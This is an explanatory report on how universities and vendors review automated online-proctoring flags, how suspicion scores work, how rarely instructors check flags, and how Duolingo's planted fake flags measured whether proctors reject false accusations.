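# How instructors review automated exam-proctoring flags, and why wrong flags become misconduct referrals

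## What happens between an exam flag and a misconduct referral?

In online proctoring, students take an exam on their own computers, usually at home, while software records them through the webcam and often captures sound and the screen. Universities adopted it widely in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed their exam halls. Many of these systems also flag moments or whole sessions that the software counts as unusual, such as when a face is missing from the picture or there is a voice in the room. A flag is not a finding of misconduct, so a person should examine the recording and judge whether the flagged behavior suggests cheating before anyone accuses the student.

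The full path runs as follows, though universities differ in the details and some skip a step.

| Step | What it is | Who acts | How the matter can end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Video, sound, screen and browser data from the exam | Software, under the instructor's settings | The instructor leaves a recording option off |
| Flag | A mark on something unusual | Software or a live proctor | The instructor gives that behaviour no weight |
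| Suspicion score | A number or level that sums up a session's flags | Software | The instructor changes the settings and the score falls |
| Triage | Deciding which flagged sessions to review, in what order and how closely | Instructor or company staff | Nobody opens the session |
| Review | Examining the recording or browser records for a rule violation | Instructor or company staff | The reviewer finds an innocent explanation |
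| Talk with the student | A meeting or an email exchange | Instructor | The instructor accepts the student's account |
| Referral | Sending the case to the integrity office, the unit that handles misconduct proceedings | Instructor | The office decides that the case is outside its remit |
| Finding | A decision on whether the student broke the rules | Usually a hearing panel | The panel finds no violation |

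Suppose a student named Ines takes a closed-book exam in her bedroom without cheating. She reads the hard questions aloud to herself and looks at the wall while she thinks.

### Who watches the exam

If Ines's university uses automated proctoring, nobody watches her during the exam. The software records her and raises flags, and any human review comes later. In live proctoring, a proctor, often an employee of the vendor, watches remotely and can interrupt the exam. *ProctorU Service Line Comparison*, a help page from March 2026, lists the automated service, Record+, at $6.50 per quiz and the live service, Live+, at $15 for a one-hour quiz.

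A vendor's staff may also review the recording after the exam. Meazure Learning, the company behind ProctorU, says in *Proctoring in Focus, Part 1* that specialists watch every recorded session in full, including the parts without flags, and write an incident report. The university receives the report within 24 to 72 hours, according to the company's *Higher Education*. The report describes only a "potential breach", in the words of ProctorU's *How to Review an Incident Report*, and someone at the university still has to decide what to do about it.

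Some services combine these arrangements. At North Dakota State University, an automated flag from Honorlock, another vendor, brings in a live proctor, as NDSU's *What to Know About Honorlock Proctoring This Fall* (2026) describes. The proctor watches more closely and may join the session to tell the student to stop. A proctor there could ask Ines to read silently, and the matter might end there. Ohio State University uses Honorlock without the live feature, so knowing which product was used isn't enough to tell whether anyone watched the exam live.

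### From recording to flag

The instructor's settings, and sometimes the university's rules, determine what the software can flag. At the University of Pittsburgh, Ines's voice would not be recorded, because the provost's guidelines prohibit audio recording in virtual proctoring, according to the university's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)*. Where the microphone is on, she can expect flags for both of her habits. Brigham Young University's *Proctorio FAQ* for instructors lists "looking away from the computer screen" and "too much talking" among the behaviours that Proctorio, a widely used proctoring browser extension, flags automatically.

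Camera and microphone flags differ from an activity report, which records what a student's account or browser did during the exam, such as leaving the exam page. Vendors often show both in one list. University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* lists a missing face, a spike in sound and a single voice alongside attempts to leave the test window, copy text or visit an unauthorized website. The two kinds of entry need different checks. A reviewer can quickly check a missing-face flag against the video. An entry for leaving the window shows that something happened in the browser, but the reviewer needs the screen recording or the student's explanation to learn what the student was doing. Ines's activity report is empty, which counts somewhat in her favour but cannot rule out a phone or a helper in the room.

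### How the software computes a suspicion score

In 2021 Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, described how Proctorio's score worked in an experiment with 30 student volunteers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The calculation draws on two sorts of measure:

- **Metrics** cover particular behaviours, including leaving the exam page, copying and pasting, sound, head and eye movement, and a second face in the picture. The instructor gives each metric a weight.
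- **Abnormalities** are differences between one student's behaviour and the average of the group. The instructor can switch each of these comparisons on or off.

The output is a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and a count of flagged abnormalities. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. Instructors can change these thresholds.

BYU explains the level as the share of video frames that include an abnormality. Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview* says the level combines the suspicious frames with abnormal behaviour found by comparing students. On either account, the level measures how much the software marked under the settings in use, so a level of 60 does not mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. When students are compared, one can stand out because everyone else sat unusually still. The comparison requires more than three attempts,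 according to Fullerton's guide, which advises instructors to wait until all students have finished.

The weights strongly affect a session's score. Proctorio's default profile at Twente gave a weight of 1 each to sound and to head and eye movement. The researchers also built an audio profile that raised the weight of sound to 3 and switched on the comparison of sound levels across the class. On the same recording, the score of one student who was cheating through an audio call rose from 36 to 62, from the bottom of the medium band into the high one. Of the 40 recorded sessions (some students had to restart), none reached 60 under the default profile and nine did under the audio profile. A heavier weight on sound can also raise the score of an honest student who murmurs.

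Bergmans and colleagues report that instructors can change what counts as suspicious before, during or after the test. Oregon State Ecampus' *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* recommends doing so when too many students have flags. If noise at home has set off flags for nearly everyone, the instructor can lower the weight for audio, and Proctorio recalculates the scores. Ines's level might drop from 61 (red) when the exam closes to 34 (green) without anyone watching her video.

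Proctorio still works in much this way in 2026. Ohio University's *Getting Started With Proctorio (Instructors)*, a guide to a service that opened to the whole university in July 2026, describes sliders for weighting the metrics, optional comparisons between students, and a list of sessions ranked from highest to lowest suspicion level. The guide gives no numerical boundaries, so the cut-offs at 35 and 60 may have changed. It is also inconsistent about when settings lock. According to one passage, they all lock when the first student begins, but according to another, instructors can update the behaviour settings at any time. The second passage matches the guides from Fullerton and Oregon State, where only the exam settings lock (those that control what the software records and blocks).

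Proctorio's default settings seem to have changed. The Twente researchers found a default profile with working weights, but according to Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, the default suspicion level is zero, so nobody is flagged until an administrator adjusts the settings. If so, the score now depends even more on the settings a university chooses.

Respondus Monitor, a webcam add-on to an exam browser that blocks other programs, rates each session's "Review Priority" as Low, Medium or High, with a green-to-red bar showing the quantity and severity of the flags. Respondus computes the priority from webcam video, device and network data, and the student's interaction with the exam, applying weights and other adjustments. Instructors choose among three sensitivity levels. "Strict" adds a flag for a partly hidden face, and "Relaxed" depends less on detecting a face. The company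 recommends "Relaxed" for exams in which students write on paper or consult notes.

Respondus Monitor is also still in use, and its rankings can change after the exam too. Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* (2024, revised June 2026) tells instructors to choose the sensitivity after students finish, and the priorities and rankings then update immediately. Ines might fare differently here than under Proctorio because Respondus's list of flags, which it calls incomplete, includes none for speech. But turning her head could still cause the software to lose her face and mark her as missing.

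### What vendors say a flag means

Vendors say that a flag is not a finding of misconduct. "Flags aren't cheating", Respondus tells instructors. In an older version of the same page, still available on a university help site as UCA's *Respondus Monitor*, the company also acknowledged that the system produced more false positives than true ones. The current page omits that sentence. Proctorio leaves exam administrators to investigate any concern and decide how to proceed. When US senators questioned the industry, the company answered that "our software does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity". ExamSoft likewise left the final review to the institution.

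The digital-rights group EFF, which quoted those answers in 2021, called the position blame-shifting because companies advertise that they can detect cheating, then point to the schools when students object to a wrong flag. The criticism is partly fair, since vendors choose the categories, the colours and the order of the list, and they have not always labelled flags so cautiously. Examity, a proctoring service since merged into Meazure, used yellow flags when "a rule is broken but cheating is not apparent". Reading questions aloud and frequent eye or head movement were both yellow, so Ines would have had two yellow flags. But Examity headed its red flags "Violation", which reads like a finding.

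Universities have nonetheless accepted this division of labour. Chico State's 2026 *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* makes instructors responsible for reviewing flagged activity and tells them not to rely on the flag alone when deciding about misconduct. Because the vendor disclaims the decision and the university leaves it to the instructor, the instructor becomes the main protection that a student like Ines has against a wrong accusation.

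### Triage and review

Before the instructor can clear Ines, somebody has to open her session. Advice on this varies widely. The Technical University of Eindhoven recommended that staff always check the top 20% of suspicion levels by hand, and Bergmans and colleagues point out that in a regular workflow under this rule no student below the top fifth would ever come under suspicion. Their own reviewers watched a video in full if its level was above 30, clicked through the peaks from 21 to 30, and made only a spot check at 20 or below. Oregon State Ecampus expects instructors to need a few brief snippets for select students. Ohio State's *Getting Started with Honorlock for Instructors* recommends the reverse, a viewing of every student's entire recording whatever the flags show. (How often instructors follow such advice is the subject of the next section.)

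Ohio State instructors see the webcam video and the screen recording together above a timeline of flags, according to the university's *Viewing Honorlock Results*. They can jump to any flag or play the session at up to 20 times normal speed. A green check mark appears beside a session once the instructor has opened it, but it doesn't show how much of the recording the instructor watched.

How much of the recording reviewers watch could decide Ines's case. A ten-second clip shows her moving her lips and looking off camera, as a student consulting a helper would. A longer clip, with sound and the exam page visible, shows that she is reading the question aloud and that nobody replies. Chico State asks reviewers to examine the complete attempt and to consider the exam's instructions, permitted materials, any technical problems and the student's approved accommodations. If Ines has permission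 to read aloud because of a disability, or if the instructions never forbade it, the review should end with no further action.

Responsibility for this work also changes over time. Florida State University's testing center evaluated Honorlock recordings for signs of dishonesty until summer 2021. The university's *Academic Integrity* (2021) told instructors to review the recordings independently from then on.

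### From the talk with the student to a finding

Suppose the instructor watches only the short clip and remains suspicious. At Florida State the next step is a meeting, ideally by video call, which the university wants to be "non-adversarial and educational". The instructor shows Ines the relevant excerpts, and she can explain what she was doing as they watch. The instructor goes on only if the suspicion still meets the university's standard of proof. Ines then has at least five class days to choose between an agreement with the instructor and a formal route such as a hearing.

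Ohio State makes the conversation optional and gives it a narrower purpose. According to its *Faculty Obligations*, the main aim is to inform the student of the allegation. The student may comment, and the instructor may pass the comments on but should not interrogate the student. University rules require instructors to report all suspected misconduct to the Committee on Academic Misconduct, which serves as the integrity office, so an instructor who still suspects Ines after the review has little room to drop the matter.

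The referral contains a completed form, the evidence, the course syllabus and a letter from the head of department, which only confirms that the head knows of the allegation. The committee's coordinator then checks that the case falls within the committee's jurisdiction and chooses the charges. Ohio State's description of these tasks doesn't include judging whether the flagged behaviour was misconduct. After the instructor, the first person with a clear duty to weigh the evidence may be a member of the hearing panel, and by then Ines has received formal notice of the charges.

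The committee does not accept Honorlock's automated flags as evidence of cheating, but a referral may include the recordings, which give a panel a chance to see what the instructor missed. Until the case is resolved, the university presumes that Ines has not broken the code, and she may stay in the course. She has a right to a hearing before faculty and student representatives, according to Ohio State's *Students*. If she admits the charge, she can instead choose to have the penalty decided administratively, without a panel. Penalties range from an informal reprimand to dismissal, usually with a grade penalty as well. She can appeal in writing to the provost, whose decision is final. If the panel accepts that she was reading the questions to herself, her instructor calculates her grade as if nothing had happened.

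## How many flags do instructors actually review?

The few available counts suggest that instructors left to review flags on their own examine only a small share of them. All the counts date from 2021 or earlier, and the most careful one covers a single university.

### The Iowa audit

That count comes from internal auditors for the Iowa Board of Regents, which oversees the state's public universities. They examined online courses that the University of Iowa taught in fall 2019, before the pandemic. Instructors who used Proctorio could review its alerts (the auditors' word for flags) themselves or let the university's Distance and Online Education office do it.

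Miller (2020) reported the results in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, published in the Cedar Rapids newspaper *The Gazette*. The auditors found that 73% of instructors had declined the office's help, and only 14% of alerts in their courses were reviewed. The other 27% had the office review their alerts, and over 90% of alerts in their courses were reviewed.

The 14% figure therefore doesn't describe the whole university. If every instructor had received the same number of alerts, the overall share would have been about 35%, but Miller doesn't report how the alerts were spread. The 14% figure also doesn't show whether a few instructors checked every alert and the rest checked none, or nearly everyone checked a handful.

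Instructors chose whether to accept help, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of those who declined may have used Proctorio only to discourage cheating and never meant to look at the alerts. This weakens the comparison less than it otherwise would, because the office's review rate depended mostly on its own staff, whose job was to check the alerts.

The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) summarizes the online education audit in one paragraph, which recommends "procedures to consistently review Proctorio alerts" but gives no percentages. The figures people cite therefore come from Miller's account of the full audit. The board's *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022) lists the follow-up as closed but also gives no review rate, so it is unclear how much the rate rose.

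### How 14% of alerts became 14% of faculty

In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling its cheapest service, in which software flagged exam sessions and sent reports to instructors without a ProctorU employee checking them first. The company had sold it on the condition that instructors would review the reports, according to *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021). Jarrod Morgan, a founder of ProctorU, said instructors weren't doing so.

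In its announcement, ProctorU (2021) said that schools or testing authorities reviewed about 11% of flagged sessions, and it cited the Iowa audit as a similar finding. Both numbers changed in later retellings. Inside Higher Ed published a version based on an interview with Morgan, EFF repeated that version, and ProctorU's chief executive gave another in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work* (McFarland, 2021).

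| Source | What Iowa's 14% is a share of | ProctorU's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, November 2020 | Alerts, in courses whose instructors declined help | None |
| ProctorU, May 24, 2021 | Flagged test sessions | About 11% of flagged sessions |
| Inside Higher Ed, May 2021 | Faculty members | About 10% of faculty members |
| McFarland, May 29, 2021 | None | 11% of recorded sessions |
| EFF, 2021 | Faculty members | About 10% of faculty members |

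The share of flags that get reviewed can be very different from the share of instructors who review any. If ten instructors receive 100 flags each and each reviews ten, only 10% of the flags are reviewed, even though every instructor has reviewed some. The Iowa audit is compatible with that pattern, so it doesn't show that 86% of instructors ignored their results. The later versions also left out that these instructors had turned down help and that the central office achieved 90%.

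McFarland's wording changes the meaning of ProctorU's figure just as much. If the software flagged one session in five and instructors opened only flagged sessions, reviewing 11% of all recorded sessions would mean reviewing 55% of the flagged ones. The wording in the company's formal announcement is probably correct, and Higher Ed Dive reported the figure the same way. But the announcement leaves out which clients the data covered and what counted as a review.

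ProctorU also had a commercial reason to publicize a low number. It sells live proctoring and review by its own staff, and both look more attractive if instructors aren't checking recordings. Jodi Feeney, chief operating officer of its rival Respondus, said in *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* that a typical university paid less than 25 cents per session for Respondus Monitor, while live proctoring often cost $25 per exam. Feeney doubted that ProctorU had ever wanted a cheap product to compete with its "lucrative human proctoring service". Respondus had a commercial interest too, because it sells automated proctoring. Shea Swauger, a librarian and researcher at the University of Colorado Denver who criticizes proctoring software, called ProctorU's announcement "ethics-washing".

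The Iowa auditors had no proctoring service to sell. Their finding makes ProctorU's 11% more believable, even though the two figures count different things.

EFF asked proctoring companies in 2021 to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss. No vendor or university appears to have published comparable counts for 2025 or 2026. Some of the data should exist, since the Respondus dashboard shows instructors whether someone has reviewed each video, according to Pearson's September 2025 help page, *Review proctored sessions*. Without newer counts, it's hard to know whether instructors have become more or less diligent since 2021.

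### How many hours review takes

ProctorU estimated that reviewing the recordings of one 60-minute exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student, so even this estimate assumes the reviewer skims. Watching every recording in full, as Ohio State recommends, would take 150 hours at normal speed. At Honorlock's top playback speed of 20 times normal, it would take seven and a half hours, but the reviewer couldn't follow any speech.

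A class of 150 is large but not unusual among courses that use this software. *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021) found that courses using Proctorio at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2020–21 averaged 135 students in arts and sciences and 99 in business. Proctorio counted 329,013 proctored assessments at Boulder, and 358 instructors used it in the fall, 309 in the spring and 109 in the summer. That works out to roughly 420 recordings per instructor per term, or about 25 hours of work at ProctorU's pace. These estimates are rough because the Boulder committee had trouble reconciling usage data from different offices.

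Most instructors would go straight to the flags instead of sampling every recording. The time this takes depends on four quantities:

hours = students × share of sessions flagged × flags per flagged session × minutes per flag ÷ 60

The example below uses ProctorU's class size. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the total moves.

| | Light load | Medium load | Heavy load |
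|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of sessions flagged | 10% | 20% | One third |
| Flags per flagged session | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Minutes per flag | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flags to review | 60 | 180 | 500 |
| Reviewer hours | 1 | 6 | 25 |

A third of sessions is a high share to flag, but it has happened before. ExamSoft's software and proctors flagged over a third of examinees in one sitting of the California bar exam, according to EFF.

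The time spent on each flag is harder to estimate. The nearest recent measurement concerns programming homework at Purdue University. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) timed staff as they checked records of how students' code had developed. Software had ranked the students by how strongly their work suggested help from an AI model. Three staff members independently reviewed the 300 highest-ranked students, along with others who ranked high on a single assignment. Each spent about eight hours on the review. The median was 1.5 minutes per student, but borderline cases took five minutes or more.

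Exam video with sound is probably slower to check than code, which a reader can skim. The Purdue reviewers also had charts and shortcuts built for the purpose, and in an informal comparison the same job took more than ten minutes per student without them. So the layout of a vendor's review page could affect total review time as much as the number of flags does. Borderline cases like Ines's also add time, because a reviewer can dismiss a barking dog in seconds but has to listen for a while to be sure that nobody is answering Ines.

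Under the medium load, an instructor who sets aside one hour reviews 30 of the 180 flags, or 17%. That is close to Iowa's 14%. The match results from the assumptions, but it shows that a busy instructor can have a very low review rate without refusing to do the work. Reviewing every flag from three such exams in a term would take 18 hours, and a reviewer's attention fades over long sittings. The formula also omits the time spent on follow-up, such as adapting and sending emails to individual students. The University of Iowa's *Sample Messages* include one that tells a student that a high suspicion level came only from sound in the room and that the instructor suspects no misconduct.

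Instructors can reduce their review load by choosing less sensitive settings, though this saves time partly by leaving some behaviour unflagged. They can also watch less of each recording. On a conference panel that Respondus published, a speaker from Delgado Community College described telling faculty that "they don't have to watch videos for 500 students". The speaker advised looking at thumbnails, flags and key moments, and checking whether a student who had been doing badly suddenly got full marks.

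The software may also add to the workload in the long run. Casagrand and colleagues worried that if instructors could monitor more students, universities would have a reason to raise class size limits. With larger classes, each instructor would have more flags to review.

### Missed cheating and unexamined accusations

The effect of an unreviewed flag depends on whether the instructor ignores it or acts on it. The Iowa auditors had the first case in mind when they warned of a growing risk "that academic misconduct may go undetected". If Ines's instructor never opens the recordings and accuses nobody, Ines is safe, but a classmate who looked up answers on a phone keeps the grade.

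The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's help page *How do I view Respondus Monitor videos?* describes the software as a deterrent and lets instructors decide how much to review. Faculty who used Proctorio at the University of Colorado Boulder likewise told Casagrand and colleagues that the chance of being caught deterred students who were tempted to cheat. On this view, instructors can get much of the software's benefit without watching any recordings.

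McFarland objects that students "quickly work out" that their teachers have no time to watch all the videos. He gives no data, and his company sells the alternative, but the objection is reasonable because deterrence depends on students believing that someone might watch, and that belief may not last if nobody ever does.

Critics of proctoring worry more about instructors who act on a flag they haven't examined. An instructor who has never heard the recording might then accuse Ines because of a suspicion level of 61. Swauger said in *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* that some institutions don't understand that the software can be wrong and may act on its reports without reviewing them. Morgan told Inside Higher Ed that punishing students in this way would be unfair.

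ProctorU's 10% figure measures how often instructors watched the videos, not how often they punished students. It therefore doesn't support EFF's conclusion that schools were clearly punishing students on automated results alone, "perhaps the majority of the time". An instructor who never opens the recordings may also never accuse anyone.

Data from the University of Texas at Austin offer some evidence that many unreviewed flags lead to no action. A university report quoted in the AI Incident Database found that faculty used proctoring tools extensively in 2020–21 but referred only 27 cases to the integrity office, which upheld 13. If instructors had routinely referred students based on flags they hadn't reviewed, the number should have been much larger. But the count leaves out any penalties that instructors imposed without a referral, and it doesn't show whether they had watched the recordings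 in the 27 cases.

Skipping review therefore probably leads to missed cheating more often than to accusations based on unexamined flags. No one knows how often such accusations happen, and the number can't be worked out from review rates. To find out, a university would need to record, for each accusation, whether anyone had watched the relevant part of the video beforehand.

Flags may also affect students whom nobody accuses. Swauger suggested that an instructor who keeps receiving alerts about students with disabilities or students of color might start to treat them differently, even if no case ends in a misconduct finding. An instructor who sees the alerts but never watches the videos would have nothing to correct the impression the alerts created.

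### Central review and instructor review

The Iowa auditors wanted a process that "holds instructors accountable when these alerts are not reviewed appropriately". According to Miller, university managers responded by having the central office review alerts by default for instructors who used Proctorio, so that someone would check the alerts even if an instructor made no choice.

Florida State moved in the opposite direction the following summer. Its testing center stopped evaluating Honorlock recordings and stopped offering live, in-person proctoring for course exams, according to the university's notice to instructors. The notice gives no reason. The university's current Honorlock page still tells all instructors to view the recordings directly and check the flags. Instructors who want a live proctor who can join a session can choose a service that costs students $4.45 per exam or $9.95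 per course, according to the university.

Neither university seems to have published a review rate after its change. Judging by the 2019 audit, Iowa's choice is much more likely to get flags reviewed. Instructors may still judge some flags better, because they know the exam and the students or can easily find out what they need. Central staff can recognize a barking dog, but they may not know that the exam allowed notes or that Ines has permission to read aloud. Instructors who know the course may not know the software, though, and Chico State, which leaves review to instructors, doesn't require them to be trained in it.

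The University of Iowa may since have divided the work between its exam office and instructors. The university says the office's full support for online and hybrid courses covers everything from creating the exam to review, while its *Guidelines for using Honorlock through spring 2026* tell students that the course instructor will review reports of suspicious activity. Both can be true if the office screens the recordings and the instructor makes the decision, but it is unclear whether central review is still the default.

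Other universities have settled on arrangements in between:

- Idaho State University has a testing center that will help review Honorlock results if the instructor asks. This resembles the offer that most Iowa instructors declined.
- At Iowa State, a separate university from Iowa, staff of the vendor SmarterProctoring look at potential misconduct first. The instructor must then review their reports and decide, according to Iowa State University's *Online and Hybrid Course Proctoring*.
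- A nursing program at Michigan requires faculty or designated staff to check every session that Respondus Monitor ranks as high priority. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure* recommends reviewing new results within 48 hours and asks reviewers to mark each finished review and note whether they found a violation.

The Michigan procedure would make skipped reviews easy to spot, since a high-priority session without a mark is plainly unfinished. It doesn't require instructors to review medium- and low-priority sessions, so it depends on the software ranking the sessions that matter as high priority.

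ProctorU responded in 2021 by moving the first review to the company. According to Higher Ed Dive, the software would still flag sessions, but a trained proctor and one other person would have to verify the suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report. McFarland claimed that faculty have 85% fewer flagged incidents to review when a proctor is involved. Under the medium load above, that would cut the number of flags from 180 to 27 and the review time from six hours to just under one.

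Instructors still need to spend time reviewing flags themselves. Tufts University's *For Instructors*, a guide to reports from ProctorU's software and human proctors, warns that most flagged actions are false positives. For example, a student may be flagged for submitting the exam and then closing ProctorU before logging out of the course site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that review by the proctoring companies would make schools less likely to catch such mistakes, because teachers would trust the companies to decide for them.

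## How well do reviewers tell false flags from cheating?

Ines depends on the first reviewer to recognize a false flag, whether that person works for the vendor or teaches the course. Ordinary exam records can't show how often reviewers do this, because nobody knows for certain who cheated. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the record looks the same whether the student was honest or cheated. To measure reviewers' accuracy, researchers need to know beforehand who cheated, so they either plant flags on sessions they have good reason to think are honest or ask volunteers to cheat.

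Few researchers have tested how well reviewers tell false flags from cheating. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, noted that there was little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating. The most direct test of how reviewers handle false flags came in 2025 from Duolingo, a language-learning company whose online English test can count towards university admission. Its trained proctors at first upheld half of the flags that the researchers had faked.

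### How Duolingo planted the flags

Proctors review recordings of the Duolingo English Test instead of watching it live. According to Duolingo, they review every session, one at a time, and can pause the recording or slow it down. Software marks suspicious moments for the proctor, who makes the final decision on whether the test taker broke a rule.

The experiment in *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) covered only flags for "copy-typing", which means typing out text from another source instead of composing it. A model assigns these flags based on keystroke timing, such as how long each key stays down and the gaps between keys. At the study's setting, it flags an estimated 1% of test takers who are not copy-typing. Ines might be one of them if she worked out each sentence aloud and then typed it without pausing.

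The researchers picked 170 sessions at random for each of two rounds. In every session, the model had raised no copy-typing flag, proctors had found no misconduct, and nobody had sought a second review of the case as borderline. They gave each session a fake flag and mixed it into the ordinary work of the proctors, who didn't know any flags were fake. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision could not hurt them.

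The first round ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. Duolingo changed its guidelines for reviewing these flags on March 28, and a second round ran from July 15 to 31. The second round used different sessions, partly because the test's content had changed and partly because proctors might have noticed they were seeing the same people again.

| What the guidelines listed | First round | Second round |
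|---|---|---|
| Irregular typing patterns | Yes | No |
| Unusual body movements | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular eye movements | Yes | Yes |
| Presence of an external resource | No | Yes |
| What to do if the video shows nothing suspicious | No instruction | Do not apply the flag |

The first row matters because the flag is already based on the typing pattern, so a proctor who upheld it because of odd typing in the video was counting the same behaviour twice. The new guidelines encourage proctors to look for corroboration, meaning evidence of misconduct that is independent of both the flag and the behaviour that triggered it. A visible sheet of notes would be corroboration. Eye movements are weaker evidence, since people also look away to think, but they are separate from the keystrokes.

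### What the proctors did with them

Proctors rejected 50% of the fake flags in the first round and 71% in the second. Belzak and colleagues estimated the change with a model that allows for some proctors being stricter than others:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + u

Here p is the chance that a proctor rejects a fake flag, X is 0 under the old guidelines and 1 under the new ones, and u is the individual proctor's leaning. The estimate for β₁ was 0.88, which multiplies the odds of rejection by about 2.4. The chance of rejection therefore rose from 50% (odds of 1:1) to 71% (odds of 2.4:1), and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large (p-value = 0.001).

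Proctors had passed all of these sessions when they had no flag. Some would probably have failed a second review anyway, because two proctors can disagree about the same recording. The researchers had no comparison group of sessions that proctors reviewed again without a flag. But ordinary disagreement is unlikely to turn half of these sessions into violations, so most of the effect must come from the flag.

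Proctors still upheld genuine flags more often than fake ones, and the gap widened under the new guidelines. Belzak and colleagues also counted decisions on genuine flags, those that the model had really raised in the same periods. Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 91% of genuine flags and 50% of fake ones, so a genuine flag was about 1.8 times as likely to be upheld. Under the new guidelines, the figures were 87% and 29%, a ratio of three.

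### Did the new guidelines let more cheaters through?

Rejections of genuine flags rose from 9% to 13%, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.003). Belzak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which more cautious proctors clear more honest test takers but also dismiss some valid cases. They add that they can't tell which rejected flags were valid, because a genuine flag may be false.

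The published rates also fit a more favourable explanation. Suppose that 18% of the genuine flags were false, that proctors rejected those at the same rate as the fakes, and that they never rejected a correct flag. They would then have rejected 9% of all genuine flags under the old guidelines (half of 18%) and 13% under the new ones (71% of 18%), which matches the observed figures. On these assumptions, every additional rejection under the new guidelines corrected a mistake.

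The match does not prove this happened. If almost all genuine flags were correct, proctors let about four more cheaters through for every hundred flags. To decide between the two explanations, Duolingo would have to plant known cases of copy-typing as well as fake flags. The authors suggest using simulated or confirmed cases in future work.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The fakes may have been easier to reject than real false flags. The model had given the chosen sessions scores equivalent, on average, to a probability of about 0.2% that the person was copy-typing. A real false flag arises when an honest person's typing looks unusual, so a proctor looking for irregular typing, as the old guidelines required, would have found some. The 50% rejection rate could well be too high an estimate for real false flags in early 2025.

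The improvement between the rounds is less certain than the 50%. No group of proctors stayed on the old guidelines, and the proctors may have gained experience or changed in other ways during the five months between rounds. The sessions also differed, though the model's scores for the two sets were very similar. Proctors treated nationalities differently, so the change in the mix of nationalities could also have raised the overall rejection rate, but only by about two of the 21 percentage points if each group had kept its first-round rate.

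All three authors work for Duolingo, which has a commercial interest in showing that its review is sound. That is a reason for some caution about the success of the new guidelines, but hardly a reason to doubt the first-round result, which is embarrassing for the company. The conference published the paper as a work in progress, and the paper does not give the number of proctors, so a reader can't tell whether a few of them made most of the errors.

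Reviewers who do well on a company's routine checks may still miss false flags. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a Duolingo presentation, reports that the proctors scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks while they were accepting half of the fake flags. The figure is second-hand, and the summary doesn't describe the checks. If most of the flags in such a check are correct, a proctor who accepts them all will score well.

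### Differences by nationality

The rates differ greatly between groups of test takers, which the overall figures don't show. The researchers compared the three largest groups in their data, which were Chinese, Indian, and "Western" (American, Canadian and French). The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, assuming one review per session.

| Test takers | Fakes rejected, old guidelines | Fakes rejected, new guidelines | p-value of the change |
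|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% (17 of 25) | 87% (26 of 30) | 0.104 |
| Chinese | 18% (5 of 28) | 71% (12 of 17) | 0.001 |
| Indian | 40% (6 of 15) | 58% (11 of 19) | 0.303 |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 23 of 28 fake flags on Chinese test takers and 8 of 25 on Western ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even in groups this small (p < 0.001). The gap between Indian and Western test takers was not quite significant (p = 0.088).

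Only the Chinese group's improvement was statistically significant. The paper's discussion section also describes the Western increase as significant, but its p-value was 0.104, meaning that a change at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the guidelines had no effect. In the second round, the difference between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer significant (p = 0.187), but the difference between Indian and Western test takers had become significant (p = 0.029). The results suggest that the new guidelines reduced the disparity for Chinese test takers. Their effect for Indian test takers is unknown, because with only 19 people in that group, one decision moves the rate by five percentage points.

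*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), an earlier Duolingo study, offers a possible explanation. It found that proctors were less likely to report violations by test takers of similar nationality to their own than by other test takers. Gender and age made no difference. About 46% of the proctors in the planted-flag study came from the Americas, 24% from Europe and 13% from Asia, so most Chinese and Indian test takers probably had a reviewer from another part of the world. However, the planted-flag study doesn't break down decisions by the proctor's nationality, so it can't test this explanation directly.

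The earlier study also found signs that decisions based on AI flags were less prone to this bias than those based on human judgement alone. The first round of the planted-flag study gives reason to doubt that this holds when the flag is wrong. These Chinese test takers had all passed review without a flag, but most failed when one was added. One untested possibility is that groups differ in how they move or where they look while typing in a second language, and that a flag leads proctors to read an unfamiliar habit as a sign of copying.

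### Flags for looking away

Copy-typing flags are unusual because the reviewer can't see what triggered them. With flags for looking away or for a voice, like the ones Ines would get, the reviewer can see or hear the behaviour and has to decide what it means. No one seems to have planted false flags of this kind, but there is some evidence on how much reviewers agree about them.

Duolingo reports that its proctors agreed more often on whether a test taker had plagiarized than on whether one had looked away too much. It found small to moderate variation between proctors overall, similar to that between medical staff measuring a patient's breathing rate. The variation fell over time, by more than half on one measure for looking away. The company credits monthly monitoring, automated tools, and retraining for proctors who judged too many people to be looking away. About 90% of proctors agreed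 with the plagiarism detector when it reported a match.

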